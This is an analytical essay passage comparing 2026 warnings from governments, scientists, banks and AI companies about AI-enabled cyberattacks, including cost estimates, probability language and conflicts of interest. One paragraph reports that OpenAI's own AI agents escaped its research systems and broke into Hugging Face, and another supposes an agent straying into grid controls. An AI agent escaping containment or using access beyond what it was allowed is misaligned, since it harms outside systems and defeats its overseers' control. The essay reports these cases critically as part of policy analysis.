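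Smaller attacks seem more realistic. GovAI judges that a grid attack causing $10 billion in damage would be qualitatively easier and suggests it as a more useful warning level. If damage grows in proportion to person-hours without power, such an attack would still be more than a thousand times as large as the Ukrainian one. But attackers are trying new kinds of target. In late December 2025, the group behind the Ukrainian outages attacked energy sites in Poland. Dragos' *Electric Grid Cybersecurity* calls this the first major coordinated attack on distributed energy resources, the many smaller sites that supply a modern grid. In 2026, Iranian hackers reportedly shut down a minor British power plant for several days with a fairly unsophisticated attack. Washington Free Beacon's *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, an opinion article, concedes that the attack did little damage.

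The states most able to attack a grid also have strong reasons not to. Hackers linked to the Chinese government have already got into American infrastructure, but Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, says in Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that states know the United States would respond to an attack, possibly outside cyberspace too. This restraint depends on governments controlling what their hackers do. The former officials Axios spoke to tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack. An AI agent that strays into a grid's control systems during a crisis could look exactly like the start of a deliberate attack.

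## How the warning compares with those of 2026

Governments, scientists, bankers and AI companies published warnings about AI and hacking in 2026, when the extra harm was still hard to measure. They mostly agree with the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues that AI will let attackers do more, but they write less about cost and much more about speed. Several of the warnings rely on the same few tests.

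### From February to the autumn

In February, an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It reviewed the research on AI risks in general, and its claims about hacking were cautious. The British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) were much blunter in April, a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In *AI cyber threats*, they told business leaders that the threat to their companies was changing and that their response had to change too.

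Three more warnings appeared in June. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) is a short statement for company leaders, signed by the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The US National Academies announced their rapid assessment two days later. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts. One of its many authors, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also co-wrote the 2018 Cambridge report. People may date that report's warning to June 2026 because somebody confused the report with one of these documents, but this is only a guess.

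In July, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) considered the danger to banks and payment systems in *A Mythos moment?*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. In late August, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Microsoft, signed OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The last of the eight was the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, a forecast to 2028. The agency gave the forecast's main conclusions to the press on 3 November, with its annual review.

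| Date (2026) | Author | Main claim | Time horizon | Evidence | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI has mostly sped up or scaled existing kinds of attack | Mainly the present | Published research and companies' threat reports | Careful choices about model access, research funding and standards |
| 15 April | Kendall and Jarvis | AI can do work that used to need rare expertise | The next year | AISI's tests, above all of Mythos Preview | Attention from boards, Cyber Essentials, NCSC advice and alerts |
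| 22 June | Five Eyes cyber security agencies | AI lowers barriers and makes attacks faster and more complex | Months | Gives no sources | Fewer exposed systems, faster patching, tighter access, plans for incidents |
| 24 June | National Academies | Sophisticated attacks need less money and expertise | Near term, then longer term | Expert judgement | Better security everywhere, with access limits only to buy time |
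| June | Saeri and colleagues | Over 10% chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | Five years, to late 2030 | Estimates by 272 experts in late 2025 | Most responsibility for AI developers and governments |
| 20 July | Aldasoro and colleagues | Cheaper discovery of flaws may favour attackers | Medium term | AISI's tests, model prices, counts of software flaws | Shared scanning and information, early access for defenders |
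| 27 August | OpenAI and other companies | Attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated | The coming months | Gives no sources | Money, AI tools and hands-on help for defenders |
| Autumn | NCSC | The UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure | By 2028 | Classified intelligence, industry, academic and public sources | Urgent investment in resilience |

### Cost, skill, speed and access

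Only the National Academies and the BIS bulletin state plainly that attacks are getting cheaper. The companies' letter uses the word "cheaper" once, about defenders' work, and the Five Eyes statement mentions lower costs only as a benefit of using AI for defence. Yet Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarised the letter as a warning that AI makes sophisticated hacking "cheaper and more accessible". Popular versions of the Cambridge report similarly predict faster attacks, although the report hardly discusses speed.

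Only Aldasoro and colleagues give a price for an attack. They estimate that a complete attack uses about 100 million tokens, which would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest.

The higher figures look much too high. Based on the price of AISI's runs with Claude Opus 4.6, a Mythos run of that length would cost around $400. The BIS estimate is 12 to 25 times that. One likely reason for the gap is that an agent rereads much of the same text at every step, and developers usually charge far less for repeated text.

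The lowest figure has the opposite problem, because it is the price of an attempt by a model that may never succeed. So the bulletin probably overstates the cost of attacking with the best models and understates it for the worst. Its conclusion that cost will stop few attackers still seems right, since a ransomware group can afford even $10,000.

Kendall and Jarvis make the strongest claim about skill. In their letter, they wrote that the most serious attacks had relied on "a small number of highly skilled criminals" and that this was changing. (Some of the worst attacks, such as Stuxnet and NotPetya, were the work of states.) Their evidence was AISI's test of Mythos Preview, which measured what the model could do by itself. They didn't mention that only Anthropic's chosen partners could use the model at the time, and they cited no experiment with beginners. When RAND published one six weeks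 later, novices with chatbots had mostly failed. RAND's follow-up with a coding agent then made the ministers' claim look much more plausible, so it seems to have been early rather than wrong.

To describe the speed of progress, the ministers relied on an AISI figure that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months rather than every eight. AISI's published estimate in February had been 4.7 months, which means about sixfold growth a year rather than eightfold. More importantly, AISI's estimate is of the length of task a model can complete. A model that can handle tasks eight times as long won't necessarily cause eight times as many break-ins, and a business leader who read only the letter might not realise that.

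The Five Eyes cyber security agencies were concerned about a different kind of speed, how quickly a flaw is exploited after it is discovered, so they advised companies to patch faster. Their concern is one of the best supported in any of the warnings, because Mythos could write a working exploit half an hour after a patch came out.

The warnings are vaguer about who will get access. The Five Eyes agencies refer only to "malicious actors". The NCSC had been more specific in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. It expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on AI models and sell the resulting tools as a service, which would help novices, "from a low base", to gather information and cause disruption. The capability could plausibly spread this way, because ransomware already has.

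The popular version of the Cambridge warning groups criminals, terrorists and hostile states together, but official warnings in 2026 seldom did. The two open letters, the Five Eyes statement and the BIS bulletin don't mention terrorists. The closest reference is a remark by Aldasoro and colleagues that some individuals attack for "profit, notoriety or ideology". The NCSC's public warnings are mainly about states. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports a June speech in which the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, traced three-quarters of the past year's attacks on critical infrastructure to hostile states. In November the agency judged that China was probably the best equipped to carry out AI-powered attacks on that infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within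 two years* (2026).

### What "likely" means to the NCSC

When the NCSC writes "likely" in an assessment, it has a range of percentages in mind. British intelligence analysts use a common scale, which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out:

- remote chance: up to about 5%
- highly unlikely: about 10% to 20%
- unlikely: about 25% to 35%
- realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50%
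- likely or probable: about 55% to 75%
- highly likely: about 80% to 90%
- almost certain: about 95% or more

The scale has gaps because the percentages are approximate. Analysts use words rather than figures such as 55% because most of their judgements don't come from numerical data, and an exact percentage would make a judgement look more precise than it is.

Analysts also rate their confidence in each judgement as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of their sources, how carefully they examined those sources, and how quickly the situation is changing. Two analysts could both call an attack "likely", one after reading ten years of incident reports and the other after hearing from a single informant. They would give the same probability with very different confidence, and the second would be more likely to change their mind.

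Some of these words mean something different in ordinary conversation. In May 2025 the NCSC considered it "unlikely" that anybody would develop fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027. On the scale, that means a chance of between one in four and one in three, though many readers would take it to mean that they needn't worry.

Reporters don't always keep the original wording. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) has "will" in the headline but "will likely" in the article, while Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* reports that such attacks "could" happen. The headline of the NCSC's own announcement, *Cyber chief*, describes the UK without qualification as "facing" them within two years. If the underlying judgement was "likely", there was still a 25% to 45% chance that the attacks would not come.

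How bold the forecast is also depends on what counts as an AI-powered attack on infrastructure. In August, Axios described an attack on American water systems that used a script AI had apparently written. If an attempt like that counts, the forecast is almost sure to come true and gives people little information. The 2028 prediction is much bolder if the attack has to cut off the water.

The Five Eyes agencies and the AI companies don't use a scale. They state flatly that AI "lowers barriers", in the agencies' words, and that attacks "will become far more widespread", in the companies'. Neither document defines how many more attacks would confirm its claim, so it will be hard to show later that either claim was wrong.

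### The survey of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues did ask experts for numerical estimates of how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage of similar size to something less tangible, such as democracy. They ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates with their reasons, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

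On average, the experts gave "weapons and cyberattacks", one of the 24 risks, a chance of more than 10% even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce it. Only five risks stayed above 10% with those steps. Another of the five was "dangerous capabilities", which includes AI systems that hack without a person directing them. Its estimated chance was 21.5% if nobody took new precautions.

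This supports the warnings about hacking less than it seems to. The category combines cyberattacks with biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons, so an expert who worried only about engineered viruses could have given it a high number. The financial threshold is also low for a five-year period. Ordinary cybercrime already costs something like $500 billion a year, so if the experts added up losses over all five years, a 4% rise would be enough to reach the threshold, though few people would call that a catastrophe.

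The panel may also find it hard to give small probabilities. It gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with precautions. If each chance were exactly 5% and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but it is hard to believe that most of the panel expected anything close to this. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

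The ranking is probably more useful than the percentages. A large and varied group of experts placed weapons and cyberattacks among the five most severe risks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The percentages are out of date because the experts gave them without knowing about any of the models that caused the alarm in 2026.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain

The National Academies expect attackers to benefit first and defenders perhaps later. AI can greatly shorten an attacker's work by reducing the steps needed to search for flaws, write exploits and compose deceptive messages. A security team's work is harder to shorten, as it includes checking alerts, coordinating several departments and keeping everything running during repairs. Chismon similarly argues that attackers can automate more freely.

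In the longer run, the National Academies think that defenders could check their systems continuously rather than periodically. Defenders could get more out of the same AI than intruders because they can see their whole network, while an intruder has to discover it piece by piece. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) quotes Paul England, who co-wrote the National Academies report and sees the main task as shortening the period of higher risk before defenders benefit. The prediction is hard to use because nobody estimates how long that period will last, and two years of higher risk would be a very different problem from fifteen.

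Both the National Academies and Aldasoro and colleagues use the old argument that a defender has to protect everything while an attacker needs only one way in. To see how strong it is, suppose a company has 200 systems, each with a 1% chance of containing a flaw that would let an attacker in. The chance that at least one system has such a flaw is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If AI helps the company remove half of the flaws, the chance falls only to 63%. Removing nine-tenths of them lowers it to 18%.

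These numbers are invented, but they suggest that defenders get most of the benefit of AI only after they have used it nearly everywhere. The argument also covers only getting in. Once inside a network with good monitoring, an intruder has to avoid every alarm, since a single mistake can be enough for the defender to notice.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the balance between attackers and defenders "critical but dynamic" and doesn't predict which side will gain. It says the balance depends partly on decisions about access to models, research funding and standards. For example, a hospital can't safely use an AI security tool without knowing how often it makes mistakes, and there is no standard way to check, while criminals can use AI without that assurance.

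The companies' letter is the most hopeful. It describes the present as a "defenders' window", in which AI can help repair weaknesses built up over many years. This seems to conflict with the National Academies, who expect the near future to favour attackers, but both could be right about different organisations. Large software makers with early access to the best models have had a good chance to get ahead, unlike a local hospital that has never used them. Defenders have also lost part of this advantage, since Kimi K3.1 Pro became free to download less than three months after the letter.

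Aldasoro and colleagues add an economic reason that defenders may do too little even when they have the tools. Suppose 40 banks use the same software, and a thorough search for flaws costs $50,000 and would save each bank $5,000 in expected losses. No bank would pay for the search on its own, although the 40 together would save $200,000. The bulletin therefore recommends that financial institutions coordinate their scanning and share what they find. This is one of the few proposals in the eight documents that go beyond good security habits.

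Most of the other advice is familiar. The Five Eyes agencies write of their own list that "these actions are not new", and Kendall and Jarvis acknowledge that the steps they recommend are the same ones that protect against ordinary attacks. A company that installs its updates will therefore benefit even if the warnings turn out to be exaggerated. The advice helps less where the difficulty is money or old equipment. In November Horne blamed years of "tech on the cheap" (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Replacing a water company's control systems, for example, may take years.

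### How many separate warnings there were

Some of the eight warnings from governments, scientists and companies share evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than their number suggests. The ministers' letter relies on AISI's test of Mythos Preview. *Ofcom letter to operators of an essential service* (Black), from the communications regulator, then repeated the warning and linked to both that test and the ministers' letter. The BIS bulletin takes most of its evidence about AI's abilities from AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It also cites Anthropic's own account of Mythos and, among the official responses, the Five Eyes statement. Horne signed that statement as head of the NCSC, which had worked with AISI on publishing its earlier results.

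A test result doesn't become more reliable when more agencies cite it. Suppose a result is three times as likely if AI gives real attackers a large advantage as it is if AI doesn't. Someone who started at even odds should now put the odds at 3 to 1, or 75%. Three independent results of the same strength would raise the odds to 27 to 1, or about 96%, but three agencies citing one test leave them at 3 to 1. If the lack of active defenders in AISI's early networks made Mythos Preview look more dangerous than it was, every document that relied on AISI's result contains the same mistake.

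The February report and the expert survey don't have this problem, because both came before Mythos Preview. They are also the least specific about what AI can do. The February report drew on companies' accounts of real attacks and warned that it is hard to establish whether AI caused the changes it describes.

Aldasoro and colleagues counted the critical flaws reported in all kinds of software, and found about seven a day from 2018 to 2021, ten a day from 2022 to 2025, and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. Security fixes in Firefox also rose sixfold in a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

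These figures are independent of AISI's tests, but they mostly measure defenders' activity, because a flaw is counted when somebody reports it, usually so that somebody else can fix it. The last period covers only seven weeks, and the authors point out that the number of flaws also grows with the software industry and the number of people looking. Their figures for actual data breaches rise sharply in 2025 but stop before Mythos existed. The bulletin's best new evidence therefore shows defenders finding and fixing more flaws. Its main conclusion, that attackers may gain more, rests on the argument that an attacker needs only one way in.

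The NCSC's forecast may be the most independent, since its analysts can use classified intelligence as well as public research. They may know what Chinese or Russian hackers are doing with AI, which no laboratory test can show. But nobody outside government can check this, or tell how much of the forecast comes from secret sources rather than the AISI results everyone else has read.

For these reasons, the eight documents provide perhaps three or four pieces of evidence, not eight: tests of what models can do, reports of real incidents, counts of software flaws, and expert opinion. AISI's tests have the most influence, and they are much better evidence of ability than of how often anyone will use it.

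### Companies that sell the models and the defences

OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that can attack computer systems and also help to protect them. The more worried their customers are, the more they will spend on these models. The August letter advises every organisation to use "capable, lower-cost models for broad coverage" and the most advanced ones for the hardest problems, which is roughly what an AI company would want its customers to buy. It also asks governments to fund cyber defence and to expand the programmes through which AI companies give approved defenders access to their best models.

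Many of the other signatories sell security. The list in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* includes CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and dozens of smaller firms, along with insurers and security consultancies. Moonshot and Z.ai are not on it. The signatories ask a lot of others, but Axios notes that they made no commitments and set no deadlines or specific investments for themselves.

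The day before the letter came out, OpenAI published a technical report on an incident in July, when its own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes how the agents got out of OpenAI's research systems and combined previously unknown flaws with leaked login details. He concludes that companies must find their flaws before attackers do, though one could also conclude that OpenAI should have controlled its agents better. The letter, which both OpenAI and Hugging Face signed, doesn't mention the incident.

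Outside tests by AISI and RAND support part of the companies' warning, so it is more than advertising. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, independently assessed the Hugging Face incident and found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, which makes the incident very hard to explain as marketing.

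Calling your own product dangerous is also a risky way to sell it, as the American restrictions on Anthropic's models in June had shown. Security companies don't obviously profit from alarm about AI either. Aldasoro and colleagues found that these companies' shares fell sharply when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, apparently because investors thought AI might replace their products. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose shares were among those that fell, later signed a letter recommending "strengthening existing tools with AI".

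The outside tests support only part of the letter. They show that the models are capable, which is what the companies know best, but not that attacks will become far more widespread within months or that buying access to a frontier model is the best use of a small hospital's security budget. A hospital with unsupported computers and no backups might be better off spending the money on fixing those problems first.

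Governments also have interests. Kendall and Jarvis used their letter to promote a security bill then before Parliament, and they called AISI the most advanced government capability of its kind in the world. The National Academies' report is freer of such interests than most because a family fund paid for it.

### How the official view changed

Between February and December the official tone changed from cautious to urgent, partly because different people were speaking. Ministers who want companies to act will write more forcefully than scientists reviewing research, even if both believe the same things. It is fairer to compare one organisation's statements over time, and the NCSC has published enough to do this.

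The NCSC's general view of how AI helps attackers has hardly changed. In May 2025 it thought AI was "highly likely" to increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods, without creating new ones. In its 2026 annual review it again used "highly likely", this time about the speed, scale and efficiency of attackers, and added that AI is unlikely to change their basic goals. The February report by Bengio's panel also found that AI had mostly accelerated familiar attacks. Both assessments agree on this point with most of what Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2018.

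The larger change is in what AI can do without a skilled person. In May 2025 the NCSC called full automation of advanced attacks "unlikely" and said skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". The February report took a similar view. AISI's April results with Mythos Preview called that view into question, and Zero Energy disproved it for the best models. Few people would now call full automation "unlikely", though the NCSC's forecast has not strictly failed, because Zero Energy was a test and no advanced attack on a real, well-defended company is known to have been fully automatic.

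The NCSC's forecasts about targets also became more serious during the year. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the NCSC's June judgement that attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale by 2028. In November the agency warned more directly of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure over the same period, possibly including ransomware.

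The Five Eyes statement, which Horne signed in June, gives a timeline of "not years, it is months" for new models to transform what attackers and defenders can do. The NCSC's forecast, with its date of 2028, concerns what attackers will actually do with those models. Criminals and spies need time to adopt a new tool, so a gap of a year or two is plausible.

The gap looked shorter by 1 December, when the NCSC wrote in a blog post, not a formal assessment, that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could already compromise some British company networks. The official probability scale includes "realistic possibility" but not "possible" by itself. Taken literally, the NCSC's phrase would cover anything from a slim chance to about 75%. The NCSC had published its forecast to 2028 only weeks earlier and had evidently not had time to turn the new results into one of its usual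 judgements.
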